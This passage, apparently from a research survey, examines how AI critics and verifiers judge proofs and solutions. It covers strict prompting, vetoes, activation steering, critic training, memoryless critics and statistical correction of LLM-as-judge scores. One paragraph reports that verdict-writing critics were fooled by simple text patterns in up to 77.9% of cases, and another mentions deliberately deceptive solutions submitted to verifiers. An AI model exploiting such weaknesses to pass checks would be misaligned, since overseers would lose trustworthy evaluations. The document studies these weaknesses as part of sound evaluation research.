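If half of GPT-5-mini's supposedly wrong rejections were justified, its acceptance rate on proofs that really were correct would be about 92% rather than 85%. But the researchers were reviewing their own method's mistakes, in samples of only 10 to 20 proofs each. They confirmed that nearly all of Qwen3-30B's extra rejections were unfounded.

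More checks can't fix that because, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out, another check under a veto can add objections but never withdraw them. Adding checks therefore lets fewer errors through but raises more false alarms, so users can choose the number of checks according to how harmful each kind of mistake is. A veto shared among different models works the same way. Jain and colleagues found that it beat majority voting on student feedback, though the models' low individual rejection rates limited it.

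### VerifySteer: stricter only where it seems needed

Zhou and colleagues found directions in a critic's hidden states that made it stricter or more lenient, but steering it towards strictness on every check made it reject many correct solutions. VerifySteer tries to avoid this by choosing when to steer the critic and in which direction.

Before the critic writes anything, a *probe* reads its hidden states. The probe is a small neural network that estimates the probability $q$ that the whole solution is correct. For Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, the settings were:

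- If $q$ is at most 0.5, use the strict direction.
- If $q$ is at least 0.7, use the lenient direction.
- If $q$ is in between, leave the critic alone.

A *gate* then controls where to intervene. At each blank line between paragraphs of the written check, it uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the hidden state and the chosen direction point the same way. It applies the same push as in the earlier steering experiment only if the similarity is below a cutoff $\rho$.

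For Qwen3-8B, $\rho$ was 0, so the gate pushed only hidden states that pointed away from the chosen direction. Without the probe, the critic balanced the two rates less well, and without the gate it located fewer errors. Pushing a hidden state unnecessarily can make the critic identify the wrong step as the error.

| Critic and benchmark | Method | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected at the right step | F1 |
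|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | strict prompt | 60.5% | 16.0% | 25.1 |
| | with VerifySteer | 68.8% | 19.1% | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | strict prompt | 83.2% | 60.6% | 69.9 |
| | with VerifySteer | 83.7% | 63.7% | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | strict prompt | 78.6% | 18.0% | 29.1 |
| | with VerifySteer | 76.2% | 21.5% | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | its own prompt | 76.2% | 28.5% | 41.5 |
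| | with VerifySteer | 81.0% | 37.3% | 51.1 |

Qwen3-8B's score on ProcessBench rose from 65.9 to 72.3. The strict prompt contributed 4.0 of those 6.4 points, and steering added the other 2.4. A vote of four reached almost the same score, 72.2, with four times the computation.

The best result is for FARE-20B, a model already trained as a critic. With steering, it located 59 of the 158 errors in Hard2Verify instead of 45, and it accepted 34 of the 42 correct solutions instead of 32. A stricter threshold can't explain both increases.

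On Hard2Verify, VerifySteer compares less favorably with voting than the F1 scores suggest. For Qwen3-8B, VerifySteer scored 33.4 and a vote of eight scored 31.2. VerifySteer located about four more errors than the vote but rejected about seven more correct solutions. Averaging the rates of errors located and correct solutions accepted would put the vote ahead, 55.5 to 48.9. VerifySteer's clear advantage here is that it used a seventh of the computation.

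Zhou and colleagues describe the method as training-free because it leaves the critic unchanged, but the probe needs training. For ProcessBench, they trained it on 7,152 labeled solutions and ran the critic 16 times on each solution in the collection used to build the method. The computation they report per solution excludes this preparation.

They also chose the layers to steer partly by performance on the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, and used different steering strengths for easy and hard sets. The gains on that benchmark may therefore be slightly overstated. Steering also requires access to the critic's hidden states, which companies don't normally provide for proprietary models.

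### Training a model to be a critic

VISCO provided early evidence that training helps. It included LLaVA-Critic, a model trained to evaluate answers and built from LLaVA-OneVision, a general vision-language model.

| Critic | F1 for answers | F1 for steps | F1 for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 14.5 | 14.9 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 32.0 | 28.7 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 47.1 | 42.0 | 22.2 |
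| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 53.9 | 50.9 | 28.2 |

The 72-billion-parameter version became the best open critic in the study. Its better explanations suggest that it didn't just reject more often, though F1 can't show whether that is true. The small version still scored below a coin flip on both answers and steps, possibly because it rarely rejected anything.

The benefits vary by visual task. *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) used critics to guide a model's reasoning one step at a time. With LLaVA-Critic, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on one set of visual questions but fell below the unassisted model's 56.1% on a test of three-dimensional spatial reasoning. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025), a successor to LLaVA-Critic, used reinforcement learning to train critics and found that this also made them better at answering questions. Training Llama-3.2-11B this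 way improved its results on 20 visual benchmarks by 2.6% on average. Those benchmarks measure problem solving, so the gain doesn't show whether the model became more willing to reject answers.

Tang and colleagues designed their training to make the critic less reluctant to reject answers. Without a reference solution, Qwen2.5-72B often "rubber-stamped" wrong solutions, so they showed it a reference while it wrote its training critiques. The trained critic works without a reference.

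The work started with 452,000 problems and collected 665,000 solutions from seven models, half of them correct. About 342,000 of the critiques passed the filter, and 170,000 were used for training, again split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. The even split matters because training only on flawed solutions could teach a critic to reject everything. The filter also favored easier problems, keeping 92% of the critiques of grade-school problems but only 27% of those of olympiad problems, where critics most need help.

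After training, the score for finding the first error rose from 37.8 to 45.0. In a separate test, the critic had to correct a solution as well as judge it:

| Solutions under review | Right answer after critique, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All incorrect | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Half correct, half incorrect | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| The model's own | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The gain on the mixed set is a little under half the gain on the incorrect solutions. If the incorrect solutions are equally hard in both sets, almost all of the improvement came from them, with at most a small loss on the correct solutions. The critic gained very little on its own solutions, which is discouraging for self-correction.

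FARE-20B, a newer example, finds more errors than its base model but accepts fewer correct solutions. It is gpt-oss-20B trained on 2.5 million examples from several evaluation tasks. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-20B with little reasoning located 30 of the 158 errors and accepted 38 of the 42 correct solutions. FARE-20B located 45 errors but accepted only 32 correct solutions. A vote of eight raised this to about 37 without changing how many errors it found. Combining training with VerifySteer recovered fewer of the correct solutions but found many more errors.

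Training can also make a critic reject too many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, cites a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that approved only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The incorrect answers were artificially corrupted, so the 2.0% figure may make the model look better than it is. The review also reports that trained critics tend to be more accurate than general models but can fail to recognize valid answers written in an unfamiliar form.

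Training doesn't reliably protect a critic from manipulation either. In one study the review covers, critics that write out their verdicts were fooled by simple text patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not they had been trained as critics. Models that directly output a score were more robust.

Trained critics also become outdated. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that critics trained on the output of older models do poorly on the output of newer ones. On Hard2Verify, recent general models beat much larger critics trained on earlier work. Anyone who relies on a trained critic may therefore have to retrain it as the models under review improve.

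### Replacing the verdict with a program

When a model writes a program to check work instead of giving a verdict itself, the program seems to reject too much rather than too little. In *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote such programs for tasks carried out by AI agents. The programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid work but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid work. GPT-6 Astra's programs were the best overall.

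Most of the valid work that failed had received an explicit "fail", so crashes and missing verdicts can't explain the result. On average, the programs accepted 79.2% of valid work when they checked an agent's use of tools, but only 40.2% when they checked code and 27.7% when they checked the state in which the agent left its environment. A program's author has to define success in advance, so the program may reject a valid solution that the author didn't foresee.

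A perfect record of rejecting bad answers can be misleading. On the tasks that involved checking a state, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected all of a set of deliberately deceptive solutions, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the valid ones. The results don't show how the same models would have judged this work directly, so the change in format may not be the only cause of the strictness.

### A critic with no memory of earlier drafts

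A critic reviewing several drafts of the same work can remember its earlier reviews or start afresh each time. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises a proof, and another criticizes it. The critic normally remembers earlier drafts, but the system clears its memory every three rounds. If a critic with memory approves a draft, a fresh critic must also approve it before the system accepts it.

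The researchers entered the system in the second round of FirstProof, a challenge with ten unpublished research problems. On the tenth problem, the critic with memory approved the current draft in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected it each time. The human referees agreed with the fresh critics, judging that the final proof made partial progress but needed major revisions.

This case involves only one problem, and the seven drafts may have shared the same flaw. A critic with memory might mainly check whether the author has answered its earlier objections instead of looking for new ones. Schmitt and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

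Two other problems show the limits of the arrangement. On the eighth problem, a critic approved a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited works didn't prove. When the researchers later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, it identified roughly the right weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It asked for major revisions after seeing a human solution, and fully agreed with the referees only after reading their reports. Clearing the model's memory would hardly have helped, since it didn't recognize how serious the gap was. On the third problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees found it correct apart from minor revisions.

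A controlled experiment supports the idea that memory makes critics lenient, but not that it makes them worse at telling good work from bad. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three open models on checking solutions from ProcessBench. In some runs, the model had already checked and repaired a different solution earlier in the conversation. In the comparison runs, the conversation instead contained an unrelated exchange of the same length.

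After the earlier repair, the share of correct solutions that the models rejected fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt wording. The criterion became more lenient in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable change in sensitivity. The unrelated exchange had little effect, so a long conversation isn't enough to make a critic lenient.

On this evidence, a critic that starts afresh should reject more flawed work and more correct work. The researchers reviewed 50 of the false alarms by hand and found 82% of them wrong, so some extra leniency may have improved these models, but it would harm a critic that already approves too much. However, the experiment used repairs of unrelated solutions, and a critic that remembers earlier drafts of the same proof could behave differently.

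*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested reviews done in a fresh session on 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) containing 150 inserted errors. Fresh-session reviews scored an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in that original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh-session score could be due to chance. A fresh critic may therefore be most useful when the alternative is to ask the same critic again.

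A model that starts afresh still has its own blind spots. When models checked their own answers to medical image questions in *Verification Mirage*, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that critics accept more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resemble their own, and that using a critic from a different model family reduces this bias.

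A different model makes its own mistakes, though. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by the strongest outside models scored about 32% and those by a fresh session of the same model scored 28.6%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The weakest outside models did no better than a single review in the original session. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

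ProofCouncil cost about \$350 per FirstProof problem and solved six of the nine problems analyzed, while a single request to GPT-5.5 Pro per problem cost about \$12 and solved four. Fresh critics account for little of the difference in cost, because they add only one review each time a critic with memory approves a draft. Their contribution to the two extra solutions is unknown.

### Gains, losses and computation

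The results below come from different critics and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. On ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, a rejection again counts only if the critic identifies the right step.

| Remedy | Example | Gain | Loss | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LookBack | GPT-4o, VISCO | VISCore 52.2 → 57.7 | unknown; "incorrect" verdicts rose above the true share of errors | about 14 requests instead of 1 for a four-step answer |
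| Strict prompt | Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | rejection 55.2% → 60.6% | none | 1.3 times as much |
| Strict prompt | Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | rejection 12.8% → 18.0% | acceptance 94.0% → 78.6% | none |
| Majority vote of 8 | Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | acceptance 78.6% → 92.1%; rejection almost unchanged | none | 8 times as much |
| Progressive veto | GPT-5-mini, olympiad proofs | rejection 66% → 81.6% | acceptance 91.7% → 85.0%, partly due to wrong labels | up to 7 checks |
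| VerifySteer | Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench, added to strict prompt | rejection 60.6% → 63.7% | none | almost none per solution; a probe to train |
| VerifySteer | FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | rejection 28.5% → 37.3%; acceptance 76.2% → 81.0% | none | 1.3 times as much; a probe to train |
| Critic training | gpt-oss-20B → FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | rejection 19.0% → 28.5% | acceptance 90.5% → 76.2% | 1.5 times as much; 2.5 million training examples |
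| Fresh critic | ProofCouncil, tenth problem | rejected seven flawed drafts that a critic with memory approved | unknown | one more review per approved draft |

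## What do biased verdicts do to scores and self-correction, and can they be adjusted?

How much a critic's mistakes matter depends on how its verdicts are used. In self-correction, every mistake matters because each verdict helps decide whether a model changes an answer. When critics score other models, what matters is the average over many verdicts, which can be corrected without knowing which verdicts were wrong.

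### What self-correction gains

In the second part of VISCO, models revise answers after reading a critique. Wu and colleagues measure the result with the *correction gain*:

$$\text{correction gain} = \frac{\text{wrong answers made right}}{\text{all wrong answers}} - \frac{\text{right answers made wrong}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

The second term prevents a model from scoring well by changing every answer. Each model revised the answers using human critiques and, separately, using its own. The answers it critiqued were often written by other models.

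| Model | Correction gain with human critiques | Correction gain with its own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 66.4 | 4.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 2.3 | −17.9 |

All 23 models with published results had a positive gain with human critiques, but nine had a negative gain with their own. Human critiques helped more when they included verdicts and explanations for each step, but adding this detail to the models' own critiques didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

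A positive gain doesn't guarantee better accuracy, because VISCO has 1,143 right answers and only 502 wrong ones. A model that fixed 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled 20% of the right ones would have a gain of 20, but it would fix 201 answers and spoil 229. Llama-3.2-90B, with a gain of 4.4, lost accuracy if it spoiled more than about 3.4% of the right answers. GPT-4o would have had to spoil more than 22% to lose accuracy, which is unlikely.

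The results with human critiques are also a generous upper limit, because a human critique includes the true verdict on the final answer and some of the questions have only two possible answers. On those questions, a model told that "no" is wrong can switch to "yes" without looking at the picture again.

Missed errors can explain most of GPT-4o's drop from 76.2 to 28.8. If its published rate of "incorrect" verdicts refers to answers, it rejected about 56% of the wrong ones. If it also revised only the answers it rejected, and fixed the wrong ones among them as often as it did with human critiques, it would fix about 43% of all wrong answers. That would account for 33 of the 47 points lost. The rest could come from right answers that it wrongly rejected and from poor explanations. Exaggerated error propagation may also contribute by leading a model to redo sound steps, but the correction gain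 is based only on final answers and can't show this.

Self-correction also depends on how well a model can use a critique. LLaVA-Critic-72B gained 25.6 points more from its own critiques than its base model, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, gained from its own. But it also gained 25.5 points more than the base model when both received the same human critiques. Its advantage in self-correction may therefore come largely from using critiques better, although the critiques it wrote were also better.

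LookBack, which checks each claim against the picture, raised GPT-4o's gain from 28.8 to 34.9 and Gemini's from 24.9 to 36.4. This closed 13% of the gap to human critiques for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. The two smaller models tested also improved from about 6, InternVL2-8B to 11.7 and InternVL2-26B to 14.4.

All of these models date from 2024. ProofCouncil's advantage over a single request to GPT-5.5 Pro doesn't show how much a current model gains from correction, because the comparison is between whole systems with very different costs.

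### How leniency compresses scores

When a critic scores a system, the usual result is the share of outputs it approves. If $\theta$ is the system's true accuracy, and $a$ and $r$ are again the acceptance and rejection rates, the critic approves a share $a$ of the correct outputs and $1-r$ of the flawed ones. The approval rate is therefore

$$P = \theta a + (1-\theta)(1-r)$$

Suppose a critic accepts 96% of correct work and rejects 25% of flawed work, roughly like the critics of student feedback that Jain and colleagues studied. If a system is right 90% of the time, the critic approves 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 93.9% of its outputs. If a system is right only half the time, the critic still approves 85.5%, so a 40-point difference in accuracy appears as an 8.4-point difference in approval rate.

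The shrinkage is the same everywhere on the scale, because the formula can also be written as

$$P = (1-r) + (a+r-1)\,\theta$$

Each point of true accuracy adds $a+r-1$ points to the approval rate, or 0.21 points for this critic. The quantity $a+r-1$ is the earlier measure of critics' ability, the sum of the two rates minus 100, written as a fraction. The table compares the lenient critic with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest critic of the student feedback.

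| True accuracy | Approved by the lenient critic | Approved by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 80.1% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 65.2% |
| 0% | 75.0% | 46.5% |

For a system that is 90% accurate, the lenient critic's score is much closer to the truth than Gemini's. But Gemini's scores are more useful for comparing systems, because they differ by 15 points between a system that is 50% accurate and one that is 90% accurate.

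A lenient critic doesn't always overstate accuracy either. Its wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out when

$$\theta = \frac{1-r}{(1-r)+(1-a)}$$

which is 94.9% for the lenient critic. It slightly underrates anything better than that. Jain and colleagues found that critics usually overestimated accuracy, but their largest single error was an underestimate: one critic approved 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, of which 92.8% was valid.

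Compression matters most when systems have similar scores. People judged 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's feedback valid and 86.5% of GPT-4's. The lenient critic would shrink this 8.9-point difference to 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from noise with a few hundred verdicts.

### Working back to the true accuracy

If one knows the critic's two rates, one can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

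$$\theta = \frac{P + r - 1}{a + r - 1}$$

If the lenient critic approves 90% of answers, the adjusted rate is (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.21, or about 71%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The division removes the bias but increases the sampling error. With 1,000 verdicts, an approval rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.9 points. Dividing by 0.21 makes the interval 4.8 times as wide, or ±8.9 points, even if the critic's rates are known exactly.

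Normally they aren't. One has to estimate them by comparing the critic's verdicts with human labels, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that accounts for both sources. If the critic judges $n$ unlabeled outputs, and people have labeled $m_1$ correct outputs and $m_0$ flawed ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{P(1-P)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_1}}{(a+r-1)^2}$$

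and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction. The published version also adds a few artificial observations to each group, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples, and cuts it off at 0% and 100%.

In simulations with a critic that accepted 90% of correct work and rejected 70% of flawed work, these intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw approval rate almost never did, except at the few accuracies where the critic's wrong approvals and wrong rejections roughly canceled out.

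If a critic is very lenient, an interval that accounts for uncertainty in its error rates may be too wide to be useful. Suppose people label 200 outputs from a system that is right 71% of the time, so about 143 are correct and 57 flawed. With 1,000 verdicts from the lenient critic, the estimate of the system's accuracy is 71% ± 21 points. More verdicts would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the critic's estimated error rates.

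### Are the verdicts worth having?

Anyone with 200 human-labeled outputs from the system under test can also ignore the critic and use the share that people judged correct. That share estimates the system's accuracy to within 6.3 points, far better than the corrected score does.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when the corrected score is more precise than using the same labels this way. If the critic's two rates are equal and its verdicts are unlimited, both rates must exceed about 85%. Even then, the critic helps only if the system's accuracy is not too close to 0% or 100%. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, none of the seven critics tested met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

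There is a less noisy way to combine labels and verdicts. *Prediction-powered inference* measures how far the critic's approval rate is from the human one on the labeled outputs, then subtracts that difference from its approval rate on the unlabeled ones. It doesn't divide by anything, so a weak critic doesn't blow up the noise. A tuned version gives the critic a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human approval rate} + \lambda\,(P_{\text{unlabeled}} - P_{\text{labeled}})$$

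Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the critic, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the basic version. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the basic version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. They also derive the best value of $\lambda$.

Their formulas give these intervals for the example with 200 labels and 1,000 further verdicts. The second critic has the same rates as Claude Opus 4.8 on recordings of computer-use agents.

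| Critic | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 96%, rejects 25% | ±6.3 points | ±20.8 | ±6.6 | ±6.0 |
| Accepts 91%, rejects 89% | ±6.3 points | ±6.2 | ±5.1 | ±4.4 |

With the best method, 1,000 verdicts from the lenient critic are worth about 18 additional human labels, while 1,000 from the stronger critic are worth about 200. Adjustment can therefore extract the information in a critic's verdicts, but a very lenient critic's verdicts contain little information.

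An important advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that it can use human labels of another system's outputs. Suppose people found an older system to be 50% accurate, but the lenient critic approved 85.5% of its outputs, an excess of 35.5 points. If the critic approves 90% of a new system's outputs, subtracting the same excess gives 54.5%. This is far below the true accuracy of 71%, because the excess shrinks as accuracy rises. The Rogan–Gladen estimator still gives the right answer, provided the critic's two rates are the same for both systems.

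### Regression on a few labeled systems

Jain and colleagues rely on the same condition. Each of their 14 critics judged the feedback of all 14 models, which gives 196 approval rates. Each approval rate should follow the formula above, with one accuracy per model and two rates per critic, so there are 42 unknowns to estimate from 196 numbers.

Approval rates alone can't determine the accuracies, because a narrower range of accuracies with critics correspondingly better at telling good feedback from bad would produce exactly the same rates. Human labels are therefore needed to fix the scale. The regression fits the approval rates while keeping its estimates close to the accuracies and critics' rates known from labeled systems. Without labels, its largest error averaged 15.8 points. With one labeled system it matched the best voting method, and with five the error fell to 1.2 points.

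The 1.2 points are less impressive than they sound. Only six systems had human labels, so with five used for fitting, each test had one system left. Jain and colleagues averaged the errors from the six possible choices, which makes 1.2 an average error and not the largest of the six. They compare it with 2.8 points for the best vote, which *is* the largest of six errors. (They also report that, with at least four labeled systems, even the worst choice of systems gave a smaller error than the best vote.)

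The six systems were also very similar in accuracy. Five scored between 92.8% and 95.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.5%. Guessing that each system is as accurate as the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points without using a critic. The regression roughly halves that error, which is a real improvement, but a test with systems ranging from poor to excellent would be much more informative.

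### Different systems, different rates

Jain and colleagues call stable rates "a strong assumption". Hard2Verify gives a reason to doubt it, because the critics it tested caught some models' errors more easily than others'.

Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two critics, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the sum of each critic's two rates minus 100, which is the number the Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by.

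| Subject | Critic | On answers by Gemma 3 12B | On answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 40 | 52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 64 | 67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 9 | 38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 18 | 53 |

The differences between the two columns could be due to chance in mathematics, but in biology they are too large for that. Mistral Large shows the same pattern as Gemma 4, so the main reason can't be that Gemma 4 is judging an older model from its own family. For Mistral Large on Gemma 3's biology answers, the confidence interval includes zero, so the critic may not have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

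A made-up example shows how much harm this can do. System X is right 70% of the time and system Y 75%. The critic accepts 96% of the correct outputs of both. It rejects 25% of X's incorrect outputs but 45% of Y's, perhaps because Y's mistakes are more obvious.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Approval rate | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy corrected with X's rates | 70% | 51% |

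The raw scores put the systems in the wrong order, with Y 4 points behind X. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on X widens Y's apparent deficit to 19 points, because the division also magnifies the mismatch. Fiedler found a similar reversal in the biology data, where using a shared set of rates produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. In his simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

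Fiedler recommends estimating the critic's rates separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share rates. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, since a small sample can hide a real difference. This check needs human labels from every system, so sharing rates no longer avoids much of the labeling. Someone who already has those labels can use prediction-powered inference, which stayed reliable in the same simulations.

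### Majority votes and vetoes

None of these adjustments changes the individual verdicts. In the example with a corrected accuracy of 71%, about 24% of the outputs the lenient critic approved are still flawed, and the adjustment doesn't identify which ones. It therefore doesn't help a model that uses the verdicts to correct itself. Combining several critics can help with both problems, because it produces new verdicts.

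Jain and colleagues first tried a majority vote, which counted feedback as valid if at least 8 of the 14 critics approved it. The largest error in a system's estimated accuracy was 14.8 points, only slightly better than the worst single critic's 17.6. Much of that error came from missing verdicts, which made it harder to reach eight approvals. When the researchers repaired most of the wrongly formatted outputs, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

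A *minority veto* worked better. It rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 critics object, so missing verdicts matter much less.

| | Majority vote | Veto by four critics |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid feedback rejected | 19.2% | 30.9% |
| Largest error in a system's accuracy, after repairs | 4.8 points | 2.8 points |

The veto, which combined fourteen critics, accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. It was only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone at telling valid feedback from invalid, with a sensitivity of about 1.2 versus 1.1 by the measures used earlier.

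The veto's errors in estimated accuracy are small partly because of where the threshold was set. Its wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out for a system that is 93.9% accurate, and five of the six labeled systems are within 1.5 points of that. At the same error rates, it would approve 82% of the feedback from a system that was right half the time. Jain and colleagues note that choosing a threshold of four required human labels, so someone with a different mix of systems would have to choose again.

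The veto's rates may also vary between systems. If it had accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback for every system, it would have overrated GPT-4 by 5.4 points, but the largest reported error is 2.8 points. Assuming the figures come from the same votes, the veto must have been stricter with GPT-4's feedback than with other systems' feedback.

### Why more critics add so little

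Voting works best when critics make different mistakes. If each of the 14 critics independently caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, all of them would miss an invalid item only $0.75^{14}$, or 1.8%, of the time. But even after the repairs, 26% of the invalid items escaped every critic.

Under the same assumption, a veto by four would reject about 48% of invalid feedback, but the actual figure was 30.9%. The majority vote rejected 19.2%, when the assumption predicts only 4%. Shared judgments therefore weakened the veto but helped the majority vote, since critics that each miss most errors rarely form a majority against an item unless they tend to notice the same ones.

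Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the overlap in critics' errors on a different kind of task, choosing the better of two responses. They sampled each critic several times and calculated the correlation $\rho$ between its errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, $\rho$ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

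A standard formula from survey statistics shows what this costs. For estimating an average, $K$ equally correlated votes carry as much information as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3, and five with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04. Accordingly, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

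Yang and colleagues predicted such results well once they accounted for the correlation. They assumed that each comparison has its own probability of being judged correctly, drawn from a beta distribution. When $\rho$ is high, most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so further votes mostly repeat the first. On LLMBar, the typical error in predicted accuracy was 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 when assuming independent votes.

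Yang and colleagues also combined critics from different families. These mixed groups still did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent, so choosing critics from different developers doesn't guarantee different mistakes. The 14 critics of student feedback also came from several companies.

Those 14 critics all missed some of the same invalid feedback, so no voting rule could reject more than 74% of the invalid feedback, even if a single objection were enough to reject an item. A single-objection rule could also reject up to about 42% of the valid feedback, because all 14 critics correctly approved only about 58% of it.
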